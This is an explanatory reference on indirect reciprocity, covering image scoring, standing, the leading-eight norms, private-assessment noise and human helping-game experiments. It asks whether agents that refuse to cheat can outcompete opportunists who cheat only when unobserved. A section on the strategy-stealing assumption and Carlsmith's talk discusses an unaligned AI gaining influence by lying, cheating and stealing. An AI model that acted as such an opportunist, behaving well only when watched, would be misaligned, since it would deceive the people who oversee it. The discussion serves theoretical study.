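# Reputation, partner choice and indirect reciprocity as rewards for refusing to cheat

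## How refusing to cheat costs an agent, and how others might repay it

Evolutionary biologists and economists use reputation, partner choice and indirect reciprocity to explain why agents that give something up to treat others well do not simply lose out to agents that exploit them. An agent here is anything that acts and fares better or worse as a result, such as an animal, a person, a firm or a piece of software. An agent that refuses to cheat gives up gains that less scrupulous rivals take. Whether the refusal survives competition depends on how other agents respond. They may keep a record of conduct and help those whose record is good, pick honest agents as partners and leave the rest, or trust an agent with more because they believe it would not cheat even if nobody could find out.

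### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

Most of the theory of reciprocity uses a simple version of it, the donation game. As LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, set it out, a player who cooperates pays a cost c and gives the other player a benefit b, while a player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. As long as b is larger than c and c is larger than zero, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns the following:

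| | The other player helps | The other player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player helps** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player refuses** | 3 | 0 |

In either column, refusing earns exactly 1 more than helping, because helping takes 1 from the helper's payoff. If both players refuse for this reason, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would each have got by both helping.

Refusing to help is not always cheating. The game describes cheating when the players have an understanding that each will do its part, and one takes the other's contribution and withholds its own. A buyer who receives the goods and never pays is in the bottom left cell.

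Biologists count the payoffs as offspring, and students of culture count them as the number of others who imitate a strategy. Either way, strategies that earn more become more common. Suppose that 90% of a large population always help, 10% always refuse, and they meet at random. Helpers earn 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 on average, and refusers earn 2.7. When the population is evenly split, helpers earn 0.5 and refusers 1.5. Refusers always earn c more than helpers, so they keep spreading. As they do, the population's average payoff, which is 2 when everyone helps, falls towards 0.

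The end point is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives cannot invade once nearly everyone follows it. Refusing to help is stable here because a lone helper among refusers earns −1 while they earn 0, and so dies out. Helping is not stable, since a lone refuser would earn 3 among helpers earning 2, and refusers would multiply. In *Why humans might help strangers*, Raihani and Bshary (2015) state the general result that defecting is the evolutionarily stable strategy in the prisoner's dilemma when players meet only once, in groups as well as in pairs.

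### Direct reciprocity

When two agents interact repeatedly, helping can benefit the helper because the other agent can return the help later. This is called direct reciprocity. Its best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, in which an agent helps in the first round and then copies what the other did in the previous round.

Let w be the probability that two players who have just met will meet again. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w). Two tit-for-tat players help each other every round, so each earns b − c per round, or an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns b in the first round and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat therefore resists invasion by defectors when (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, w must exceed one third. At w = 0.5, the players expect two rounds, so tit-for-tat players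 earn 4 with each other and a defector earns 3. At w = 0.2, they expect only 1.25 rounds, so tit-for-tat players earn 2.5 while a defector still earns 3, and tit-for-tat no longer resists invasion.

Reciprocity is harder to establish than to maintain. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in the first round of every pairing and gets nothing back, so a population of defectors is also stable. Tit-for-tat overtakes defection only when reciprocators make up a large enough share of the population. That threshold is about one in eighteen if players expect ten rounds (w = 0.9), and one half if they expect two.

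When two players both use tit-for-tat, one accidental defection can also start a long cycle of retaliation. A more forgiving variant, generous tit-for-tat, sometimes cooperates even after the other player has defected. LaPorte and colleagues point out that in the repeated game, always defecting is no longer the best response to either strategy, and that mutual cooperation is in the co-player's own interest.

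In this argument, the reciprocator helps because it will meet the same partner again and the partner will remember, whether or not it objects to cheating.

Direct reciprocity also has a narrow reach, since the same two agents have to meet repeatedly and each has to be able to help the other. Indirect reciprocity reaches further, because third parties repay help they know about. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) states that individuals rely on their own experience of a partner under direct reciprocity and on reputation under indirect reciprocity, and that concern for a good reputation can lead people to cooperate even with those they are unlikely to meet again. Indirect reciprocity needs some rule for turning observed acts into reputations. The simplest, image scoring, raises an agent's standing whenever it helps and lowers it whenever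 it refuses.

### Scrupulous agents, opportunists and open cheats

Agents differ in what they do when they expect nobody to notice. A scrupulous agent refuses certain profitable acts, such as cheating, even when it would not be found out. An opportunist behaves well when it expects misconduct to be discovered and to leave it worse off, and cheats otherwise. An open cheat cheats whenever there is something to gain.

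Most of the simple models focus on the open cheat, which is easier to deal with than an opportunist that cheats only when it cannot be caught. For example, in a partnership of up to ten rounds with the payoffs above, the partner might help until it catches the other player defecting, then stop for good. Suppose it can see what happened in eight of the rounds, but in the other two it cannot tell withheld help from bad luck, so it keeps helping. A scrupulous agent helps in all ten rounds and earns 20. An open cheat that defects in the first visible round earns 3 and then nothing. The opportunist helps in the eight visible rounds and defects in the two hidden ones, earning 8 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 22.

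The scrupulous agent's serious rival is therefore the opportunist, which cheats only when unseen. Memory, gossip and retaliation can ruin an agent that cheats openly, but they bring the opportunist the same rewards as the scrupulous agent, because the two behave identically when observed. The opportunist also keeps what it gains by cheating in secret. Each hidden round works like the one-shot game, and the scrupulous agent falls behind by c. If strategies spread according to payoff, the opportunist displaces the scrupulous agent.

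An opportunist has to predict whether its partner will see it defect, and it can be wrong. Suppose it defects in round five because it believes the round is hidden, but the partner sees. It gains 1 and loses the five remaining rounds, worth 10. At these stakes, defecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a misjudgement is below 10%. An agent that is bad at telling when others are watching may do better by always refusing to cheat, and that advantage would be enough to explain its refusal without a nobler motive.

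People's behavior suggests a mixture of opportunism and scruple. Raihani and Bshary review studies in which people cooperate more when their contributions are public than when they are anonymous, and less when a relationship is about to end or will not be repeated. They report that even fish appear to adjust their cooperation to the likelihood of meeting again. An opportunist would do the same. But people also often cooperate in anonymous one-shot games, where they gain nothing by it, and they give money away in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to a powerless recipient. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that human psychology evolved in small groups where no dealing was anonymous, so people in the laboratory still act as if they could be identified. Others point to competition between groups with different norms. Raihani and Bshary add that,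 over evolutionary time, wrongly believing oneself unobserved may have done more harm than being needlessly decent. Cooperation in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence of scruple, since a cautious opportunist who doubted the anonymity would act the same way.

A reward for good acts goes to scrupulous agents and opportunists alike, so it can drive out open cheats without favoring scruples. Scrupulous agents can recover what they lose by not cheating only if some of the reward goes to the disposition to refrain even when unseen. The natural form for such a reward is access to dealings that nobody can monitor. A shop owner who cannot watch the till will give the keys only to an employee she believes is honest. If the scrupulous agent in the example received one such offer worth 5, and the opportunist received none, the scrupulous agent would finish ahead by 25 to 22. That result depends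 on whether the owner can tell the two apart.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Writers on the long-term future of AI have also asked whether agents with good values can compete successfully with agents without them. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) formulated one hopeful premise, that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human ones) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. The more general version is that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do, and so have no inherent disadvantage.

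In the discussion beneath the essay, Wei Dai objected that the word "assumption" was misleading if the real proposal was to work towards making the claim true. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise to adopt for the sake of argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal. Wei Dai also doubted that humans could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano himself said the premise could also fail if people handed their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

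In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the assumption may well be false in important ways. He illustrates the case where it holds with a contest between a utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, and a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with a worthless goal. Both need resources first, and the utilitarian can gather them by exactly the same means as its rival, diverging only when it decides what to build. But if moral constraints stop the good agent from lying, cheating and stealing, and the paperclip maximizer is willing to do all three, the good agent has fewer strategies to choose from.

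Carlsmith distinguishes this disadvantage from a more familiar worry, that giving an AI good goals at all is technically difficult and the effort makes careful developers fall behind. Even if engineers solved that problem completely, an AI that faithfully refused to deceive would still forgo whatever it could have gained by deceiving, because the disadvantage comes from the content of its values. He also distinguishes it from arms races and other contests that leave every participant worse off. In those contests, all sides would prefer a truce and might manage to arrange one, whereas an agent that profits from a rival's scruples has no such reason to want a change.

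The argument has limits, some of which Carlsmith concedes. A constraint is a handicap only against rivals that lack it, and someone arguing that good values lose can choose the imaginable rival that is hardest to beat. A member of his audience objected that markets are competitive and yet reward those who supply what others want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. He allowed that competition might favour some cooperation, but doubted that it would favour kindness towards the weak.

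His argument shows that a constraint removes options, but not that the constrained agent ends up with less, since other agents also respond to what kind of agent it is. An opportunist can copy all of a scrupulous agent's visible conduct and still cheat in secret, which the scrupulous agent cannot do without ceasing to be scrupulous. But if others could see the difference in disposition and rewarded scrupulousness, the scrupulous agent would have an advantage that the opportunist could not copy.

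### When refraining pays

A small accounting rule helps to keep these considerations in order. It is this reference's own simplification and not a result from the literature. Refraining from an act of cheating pays when

q × V > g

where g is the gain forgone by not cheating, q is the chance that the cheating becomes known and is attributed to the right agent, and V is the value of the future dealings that the agent would then lose.

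Suppose that cheating would bring in 10 and that exposure would cost the agent future business worth 40. If the probability of exposure, q, is 0.3, the expected loss from cheating is 0.3 × 40 = 12, so the agent is better off by 2 if it refrains. If q is 0.2, the expected loss is 8, and the agent is better off by 2 if it cheats. The break-even point is q = 0.25.

The condition for direct reciprocity is a special case of this rule. In the repeated donation game, the partner always notices a defection, so q = 1. The agent gains c by defecting and loses a future worth (b − c) × w/(1 − w), so the rule again gives w > c/b. When the partner can miss a defection, q matters too. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.5, the future is worth 2, so the agent does better by refraining only if the partner detects a defection more than half the time.

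An opportunist acts on this calculation, while a scrupulous agent does not. At q = 0.3 both refrain from cheating. At q = 0.2 the opportunist cheats and gains 2 on average. By this calculation, an opportunist that always estimated the quantities correctly would never do worse than the scrupulous agent, and over ten occasions at q = 0.2 it would gain an average of 20 more. For the scrupulous agent to do as well, extra trust in its disposition or the opportunist's own errors would have to make up that 20.

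The rule treats exposure as all or nothing, ignores fines and guilt, and takes V as fixed, although an agent's future dealings depend on what others believe about it and who else they could deal with. It is still enough to identify the main threats to each kind of repayment.

Imitation makes a good record less informative. If opportunists can build the same record as scrupulous agents, q and V may be unchanged for any single act, but the extra trust meant for the scrupulous goes to both or to neither. Changed identities lower q. An agent that cheats under one name and trades under another may be exposed under the first without anyone linking it to the second. If that happens half the time, a q of 0.3 becomes 0.15 and the expected loss in the example drops from 12 to 6. Single encounters remove V. If the cheat has no future dealings at stake, with the victim or with anyone who might hear of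 it, it loses nothing even when exposure is certain, so any positive g is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

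## How a public record of conduct can repay help

The biologist Richard Alexander named indirect reciprocity and argued that human moral systems rest on it. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, turned the idea into a model simple enough to simulate. Much of the later theory builds on that model or is meant to correct it.

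### Image scoring step by step

The simulation draws two agents at random from a population and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. As in the donation game, the donor can give up c so that the recipient gains b, or do nothing. Every agent has an image score, which starts at 0 and which everyone can see. Helping raises the donor's score by one and refusing lowers it by one, whoever the recipient was. The recipient's score does not change.

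Each agent has a threshold, k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to +5, so an agent with k = −5 helps everyone and one with k = 6 helps nobody. An agent with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. After a set number of pairings, agents leave offspring in proportion to what they have earned. The offspring inherit their parent's threshold but start with a score of 0.

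In one run, Nowak and Sigmund gave 100 agents random thresholds k, set b = 1 and c = 0.1, and allowed 125 pairings per generation. Each agent had only 2.5 interactions on average, so two agents hardly ever met twice and direct reciprocity could not work. After 166 generations, every agent had k = 0. These discriminating helpers had displaced both the defectors and the more lenient helpers.

In that run, everyone knew every score. In another version, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each interaction and nobody else heard of it. The long-run share of agents willing to help a newcomer then fell as groups got larger, from 90% in groups of 20 to 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

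### How widely others must know the record

Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to a label, good or bad, to work out how much knowledge is enough. An agent is good if it helped the last time it was a donor, and bad if it refused. A defector never helps. A discriminator helps unless it knows that the recipient is bad. The probability that it knows a recipient's label is q.

Suppose that everyone is a discriminator, and that each agent gives once and receives once per round. Nobody has refused anyone, so all are good and all help. Each earns b − c per round. Now add one defector that already has a bad label. It pays nothing. With probability q, the donor it meets knows the label and refuses. With probability 1 − q, the donor does not know and helps, so the defector earns b(1 − q) per round on average. Discriminators do better when

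b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

(In the original model each agent is either donor or recipient in a given round, which halves both sides and leaves the condition as it is.)

With b = 3 and c = 1, a discriminator earns 2 per round. If donors know the defector's label half the time, the defector earns 1.5 and dies out. If they know it one time in five, it earns 2.4 and spreads. The two earn the same when donors know the label one third of the time. This is the earlier rule q × V > g, with c as the gain from refusing and b as the value of the dealing at stake. Nowak and Sigmund compare it to Hamilton's rule, by which natural selection favors helping a relative when relatedness exceeds c/b. Here, the chance of knowing the recipient's label must exceed c/b instead.

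The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a defector starts with a good label and keeps it until its first turn as a donor. The average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). At the same payoffs, this threshold is 2 rounds when everyone knows every label, 5 when q is one half, and 11 when q is 0.4.

Cooperation based on a public record is also harder to establish than direct reciprocity. If agents expect ten rounds and donors know every label, Nowak and Sigmund's formula implies that discriminators do better than defectors only once they make up about 41% of the population. If q is one half, they need about 81%. Tit-for-tat needed only about 6% at the same payoffs and number of rounds, because a tit-for-tat player that meets another keeps that partner. A discriminator draws a new partner every round, and while discriminators are rare, nearly all of those partners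 are defectors.

All cheating in this model is open, and every act counts towards the label. An opportunist that could tell when its acts would go unrecorded would cheat only then, keep its good label and finish ahead of a scrupulous agent, as in the ten-round partnership described earlier.

### How unconditional helpers let defectors in

In a population without defectors, discriminators behave exactly like agents that help everyone, since there is nobody to refuse. Both earn the same, so their shares drift at random. This drift is harmless until a defector appears. A defector with a known bad label gets nothing from discriminators but collects b from every unconditional helper it meets. With b = 3, c = 1 and everyone informed, the others earn 2 per round. The defector earns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 if 40% of the population discriminates, but if only 30% does, it earns 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 and spreads.

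When Nowak and Sigmund let one offspring in a thousand adopt a random strategy, their simulations cycled endlessly. Discriminators replaced defectors, unconditional helpers slowly replaced discriminators, and defectors then returned to live off the unconditional helpers. Cooperation lasted much longer in runs that excluded unconditional helpers.

One version of the model has the odd consequence that frequent small invasions by defectors protect cooperation. In this version, agents live for two rounds with the same payoffs, everyone knows every label, and the population starts with no defectors. If more than two thirds of agents discriminate, a defector fails immediately. If fewer than half do, defectors take over. Between those shares, defectors at first spread at the expense of the unconditional helpers, but the discriminators then gain ground and the defectors die out, leaving more discriminators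 than before. Frequent invasions therefore stop the share of discriminators from drifting too low, and defectors succeed for good only if they appear rarely.

An agent that refuses to cheat can keep every promise it makes and still decline to help those who break theirs. But in these models, agents whose principles require them to help everyone sustain defectors, which leaves the whole population worse off.

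### The cost of refusing a cheat

Image scoring penalizes the agents that enforce it. A discriminator that refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, just as it would for refusing an honest agent. An agent may therefore want to help a recipient with a bad score to protect its own score. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein made this objection in 2001, and lecture slides from the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore (ICTS, 2025) explain it.

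Suppose a discriminator meets a cheat among other discriminators and will need help before it can next give any. With the payoffs above, refusing saves it 1, but the next donor knows about the refusal with probability q and will then withhold 3, so the expected loss is 3q. At q = 0.5, the discriminator loses an expected 1.5 to save 1. In general, refusing a cheat benefits the discriminator only if c is greater than bq, but the record deters defectors only if c is less than bq. A record that deters defectors therefore also gives discriminators a reason not to punish them.

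Leimar and Hammerstein concluded that a rational agent in this setting should watch its own score and ignore the recipient's. If everyone did so, a good score would bring no reward, and nobody would have a reason to earn one. Nowak and Sigmund had already simulated agents that look only at their own scores, and found less than 0.1% cooperation. To find out why image scoring had done so well in the original simulations, Leimar and Hammerstein ran new ones with a population spread over islands, which let them vary the influence of chance. According to the abstract that ICTS reproduces, image scoring survived only when random drift was very strong or donors lost very little by helping. In Nowak and Sigmund's own runs, the donor lost a tenth of what the recipient gained.

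A rule can fix this by taking account of whom the agent refused. The economist Robert Sugden had described such a rule, called standing, in 1986. Everyone begins in good standing. An agent loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing, and can regain it by helping later. Refusing someone in bad standing does not lower the agent's own standing, so a discriminator that turns a cheat away now saves 1 and loses nothing. Leimar and Hammerstein found that standing can be evolutionarily stable, and that it usually beats image scoring even where it is not stable.

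Observers need more information under standing, because they have to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did. Nowak and Sigmund thought that Sugden's rule was probably a good approximation of how human communities work, and experimenters have since tested this in the laboratory. They also saw that an observer who does not know the recipient's record may mistake a refusal that is justified punishment for an offence, and that the mistake can spread.

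### The eight rules that sustain cooperation

Image scoring and standing are two of many possible ways to judge conduct, and Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked a whole family of them. In this family, every agent is either good or bad. Observers judge a donor by whether it helped, whether the recipient was good, and whether the donor itself was good beforehand. An assessment rule labels each of the eight combinations of these facts good or bad. An action rule determines whether an agent helps in each of four situations, given its own reputation and the recipient's. These twelve binary choices give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of assessment and action rules.

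Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, sustain cooperation. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* defines them by two requirements. Cooperation must become complete as errors become rare, and any agent that switches to another way of acting must do strictly worse when errors are small but present. The second requirement guards against the drift that undermined Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators. When occasional mistakes leave a few agents with bad reputations, discriminators and unconditional helpers no longer behave identically.

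In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) explain that under all eight rules, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation, whatever the donor's own record. An agent with a bad reputation can therefore restore it by helping someone good. A good agent that refuses a bad recipient also stays good, which is Sugden's repair. These requirements settle five of the eight entries in the assessment rule. The other three concern dealings with bad recipients and can go either way, which gives 2³ = 8 rules, none of which is image scoring.

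Under two of the eight, simple standing and stern judging, a donor's earlier reputation doesn't affect the new one. A donor who meets a bad recipient gets a good reputation under simple standing whether or not they help, but under stern judging they get a good reputation for refusing and a bad one for helping. The table compares both with image scoring.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
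|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Helps a cheat | Good | Good | **Bad** |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a cheat | **Bad** | Good | Good |

An agent that helps everyone, including cheats, takes only the actions in the top two rows. Its record stays spotless under image scoring and simple standing. Under stern judging, it loses its good name whenever it helps a cheat, and the next donor is supposed to refuse it. A good agent loses its good name this way under four of the eight rules, so whether its record earns it help in return depends on which rule the community uses.

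### When observers judge privately and make mistakes

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that all observers agree about each person's reputation, as if one authority published a list. Errors could occur, but all observers shared them. If each observer keeps a separate list, a single mistake can set observers against one another.

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) illustrates this with three agents that all think well of one another. The second helps the first, but the third misjudges the act and marks the second as bad. When the third then meets the second, it refuses to help, as its rule requires. The other two still consider the second agent good, so when they see the third refuse to help it, they mark the third as bad too.

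Hilbe and colleagues tested all eight rules under these conditions. Agents saw 90% of the interactions between others and misread 5% of what they saw. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. In each simulation, one of the eight rules competed with unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors, and agents tended to imitate whoever earned more.

Only consistent standing did well, with agents using it 89% of the time when it was available. It resembles stern judging, except that a bad agent can redeem itself by helping another bad agent. Two other rules survived 30% and 24% of the time, in cycles where unconditional helpers displaced them and defectors followed. Agents used simple standing only 0.5% of the time and practically abandoned stern judging. They used the rule known as judging half the time, but its followers ended up considering everyone bad and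 never helped anyone. Even under consistent standing, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65% across the payoffs and error rates the researchers tried.

Simple standing and three of the other rules failed because, under them, a bad agent earns a good reputation by refusing to help another bad agent. A defector surrounded by defectors does this repeatedly, so defectors' reputations improve as their numbers grow, even though they help no one. In mixed populations, followers of these four rules considered between 31% and 50% of unconditional defectors to be good.

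Stern judging collapses when observers judge privately and sometimes make mistakes. A donor helps those it thinks good and refuses those it thinks bad, so an observer who uses stern judging approves of the donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient. Suppose everyone starts out good, one judgement in twenty is mistaken, and opinions are otherwise independent. After one round of judging, 95% of observers think the average agent is good. Any two observers now agree about a third agent only about 90% of the time, so the figure falls to 86% in the next round, and then to 74%, 60%, 52% and 50%. By then, opinions are no better than chance. A defector also looks good to half the population, so its record no longer harms it. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) credits Satoshi Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki with the general result that, under these conditions, every strategy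 ends up looking good to half the population, whatever the mix of strategies.

Simple standing is more lenient and does better in the same calculation. An agent loses its good reputation only by refusing someone the observer thinks is good, or through a mistake. Approval settles at about 81% for the average discriminator and about 22% for a lone defector. With b = 3 and c = 1, the discriminator earns roughly 1.6 per round and the defector roughly 0.7.

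Fujimoto and Ohtsuki reached a similar conclusion with a fuller mathematical analysis of all 16 assessment rules that consider the donor's act and the recipient's reputation. They found that simple standing can be evolutionarily stable under private judgement but stern judging cannot. When one judgement in ten is mistaken, simple standing is stable if the benefit of help is three times its cost, but image scoring can invade it if the ratio is 1.1, and agents that consider everyone good can invade it if the ratio is 20. Simple standing is stable over a wider range of ratios when mistakes are rarer.

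This can be reconciled with Hilbe and colleagues' finding that simple standing was in use only 0.5% of the time. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked whether a large population that already uses the rule can resist a few newcomers, while Hilbe and colleagues asked how often agents in a population of 50 would use it over a long history. That history includes spells of universal defection, from which simple standing recovers badly. The rule may be able to preserve cooperation in a community that already has it, but not create it.

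Several researchers have looked for ways to make private reputations more reliable. Generous tit-for-tat avoids long feuds by forgiving some defections. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* applied the same idea to reputations, but this did not restore stable cooperation for the leading eight. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the two labels with a finer scale, so that one misread act moves an agent down a step rather than turning it from good to bad.

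More information could also help. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) note in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* that nearly all the theory has assumed that observers know little about one another, which makes agreement harder to reach. Suppose an observer looks at two acts and condemns an agent only if both appear bad. If the observer has a 5% chance of misreading each act, it wrongly condemns an agent that always helps 0.25% of the time instead of 5%. It wrongly approves of an agent that never helps about 10% of the time instead of 5%, which is a modest drawback. An agent that cheats selectively benefits more from this leniency. Even if the observer misread nothing, an agent that refuses half the time would pass three out of four of these two-act inspections, and one that refuses a tenth of the time would pass 99 out of 100.

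### Reputation in groups

Agents often contribute to a group instead of helping one recipient, and the group may contain both honest members and cheats. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends Ohtsuki and Iwasa's approach to this case. In its main version, three agents each decide whether to put 1 into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor R, and all three share it equally. If R is 2 and all contribute, each makes a net gain of 1. If one holds back, it gains 1.33 and the other two gain 0.33 each.

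The rules that performed best follow a principle Wei and colleagues phrase as "all good, help; one bad, halt". In a group of three, an agent should contribute when both others are good, and loses its good reputation if it does not. When exactly one of the others is bad, a good agent should not contribute, and keeps its good reputation by holding back. These requirements fix five of the twelve entries in the assessment rule. Each of the other seven can be either good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules, each with one matching way of acting. In groups of two, the same principle yields the leading eight.

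Under the rule, a good agent in a group of three stops contributing if even one of the others has a bad reputation. Continuing to contribute would reward the free rider, much as an unconditional helper rewards a defector, and withholding stops this before it can spread. The rule is harsh on the third member, who may have done nothing wrong but loses the benefit of cooperation because of somebody else's record. It hardly matters what the rule prescribes when both others are bad, since such groups are rare in a population that is working well.

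Wei and colleagues' counts don't fully support their claim that the principle is both necessary and sufficient for cooperation. At R = 2, with error rates of 2%, they found 656 stable combinations in which agents cooperate to some extent, and only 128 follow the principle. These 128 achieve the highest payoffs, above 91% of what error-free cooperation would yield. They are also the only ones left when R falls to 1.1 and contributing is barely worthwhile for the group, and only 24 remain at R = 1.02.

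Some mistakes do more damage than others. Wrongly giving an agent a bad name hurts cooperation about as much as accidentally failing to contribute. When undeserved good names become rarer, more rules become stable, but most of the added ones produce little cooperation.

When agents interact in groups, a population can also fail to recover from widespread bad reputations. In pairs, a population in which nearly everyone has a bad name eventually recovers under the leading eight, because a few agents get a good name by mistake and others can then redeem themselves by helping them. In groups of three, 12 of the 128 rules lack this guarantee. Under these 12, a bad agent has little chance of redeeming itself when good agents are scarce, so below a certain share of good reputations the population slides towards a state where almost everyone is bad and nobody contributes. Wei and colleagues found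 this in a model where all agents agree on each agent's reputation, so the result does not depend on the private disagreements that ruin stern judging in pairs.

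## Experiments in which people can see each other's record

Experimenters have tested these models by having people play for money and varying what each player learns about the others. Some experiments test whether people behave better when others can see what they do. Most experimenters measured how people behaved but not what they earned by it, so there has been much less study of whether people who behave well end up better off, which is the question that matters for an agent that refuses to cheat. Engelmann and Fischbacher measured both behavior and earnings in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009).

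### Helping games in the laboratory

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) turned Nowak and Sigmund's simulation into a game for human players. Players could repeatedly give money to people who could not repay them directly, and could see how often each recipient had given to others. The game lasted only six rounds. According to Engelmann and Fischbacher's summary, recipients who got help had better records on average than those who did not, and donors who seldom gave tended to give when the recipient had a good record.

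These results fit both image scoring and standing, since both rules favor people who have helped. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a 2001 experiment in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues tried to tell the two apart. They secretly instructed one player in each group to refuse every request for help. A donor who then refused to help this player would lose a point under image scoring but would keep a good reputation under standing. The group's later treatment of such donors looked more like image scoring.

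One possible reason is that standing requires extra information about recipients. Atlas of Science's *Costly reputation maintenance behavior is a building block of human cooperation* notes that researchers still disagree about whether people use such information. If they do not, human communities may rely on the rule theorists consider less stable.

A good record can also sustain contributions to a group. When people play a public goods game, the laboratory version of the common pot described earlier, contributions usually fall quickly over repeated rounds. In 2002, Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck alternated rounds of this game with rounds of a helping game, so donors could refuse to help a player who had held back from the pot. Contributions stayed high. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski later found, in *Strategic investment in reputation* (2004), that people played the public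 goods game differently depending on whether their decisions would be known in the other game, as an opportunist would.

### When only half the players can build a reputation

In an ordinary helping game, the donor's choice goes on the donor's own record, so a donor who helps someone with a good score may be rewarding that person or improving their own score. Ingrid Seinen and Arthur Schram found evidence of both motives in 2006. Many of their donors considered the recipient's score, and a substantial share also considered their own.

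Engelmann and Fischbacher separated the two motives by hiding half of the scores. They ran five sessions in Zurich, each with 16 students and 80 rounds. In every round the computer paired the players at random and made one of each pair the donor, who could give up 6 points so that the recipient got 15. A player's score was the number of times they had helped in their last five turns as donor. Each player had a public score for one half of the session and a private score, which donors could not see, for the other half. Players knew this in advance, so they always knew whether their choices could affect their reputation.

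The table gives the share of cases in which donors helped.

| | Recipient's score public | Recipient's score private |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's score public** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's score private** | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when their own score was public, but they still helped about a third of the time when it was private. Donors with private scores never helped recipients with a public score of 0 or 1, and helped those with a score of 2 less than 10% of the time. Being selective could not improve these donors' reputations, so some people evidently reward good conduct for its own sake. Donors with public scores were less selective. Some of them apparently helped recipients regardless of their scores to keep their own scores up, as Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted.

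A good public score was profitable, but in all five sessions the most profitable score was 4, not a perfect 5. Engelmann and Fischbacher calculated that a player who kept a score of 0 could expect to earn nothing per round after subtracting the cost of helping, compared with 1.39 points for a score of 3, 2.42 for a 4 and 1.92 for a 5. These figures imply that donors helped players with a 4 about 64% of the time and players with a 5 about 66% of the time. Keeping a 5 instead of a 4 therefore cost an extra 0.6 points per round and brought in only about 0.1 more.

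The players acted as if they knew this. The most common public score was 4, and the most common private score was 0. Players whose public score fell below 4 became more likely to help, and those with a 5 became less likely to. Image scoring penalizes people who turn cheats away, but the tolerance for a single refusal eases this problem, because a donor with five decisions on record could use one of them to refuse a cheat without losing by it.

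### Who earned the most

Engelmann and Fischbacher called players strongly strategic if they helped at least twice as often when their score was public as when it was private. Of the 80 players, 43 met this definition, including 20 who never helped while their score was private. Engelmann and Fischbacher also recorded whether each player clearly favored recipients with better scores. The table shows average earnings as a multiple of the session average, with the number of players in brackets.

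| | Favored recipients with good scores | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Strongly strategic** | 1.14 (20) | 1.23 (23) |
| **Weakly strategic or not strategic** | 0.69 (19) | 0.87 (18) |

The strongly strategic players earned 1.19 times the average, and the rest earned 0.78 times the average. The strategic players earned more in all five sessions, and the difference was statistically significant. Players who favored recipients with good scores earned less than those who did not in four of the five sessions, which is too few to rule out chance.

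Strategic players did better because they didn't spend points on helping when it could not improve their reputation. The 20 players who never helped in private helped 67% of the time in public, compared with 72% for players who were not strategic at all, so their public records looked similar. They also lost little when their scores became private, since donors helped recipients with private scores almost as often as those with public ones. A player had about 20 turns as donor while their score was private. Helping in half of those turns cost 60 points, and the average player earned about 194 points in the whole session.

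In this experiment, the opportunists did better than people whose helpfulness depended less on who could see it. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that if higher-earning types of player became more common, those who were strongly strategic and ignored the recipient's record would displace everyone else. Nobody would then reward good scores, and cooperation would collapse. They suggest that richer information, like that required for standing, might prevent this.

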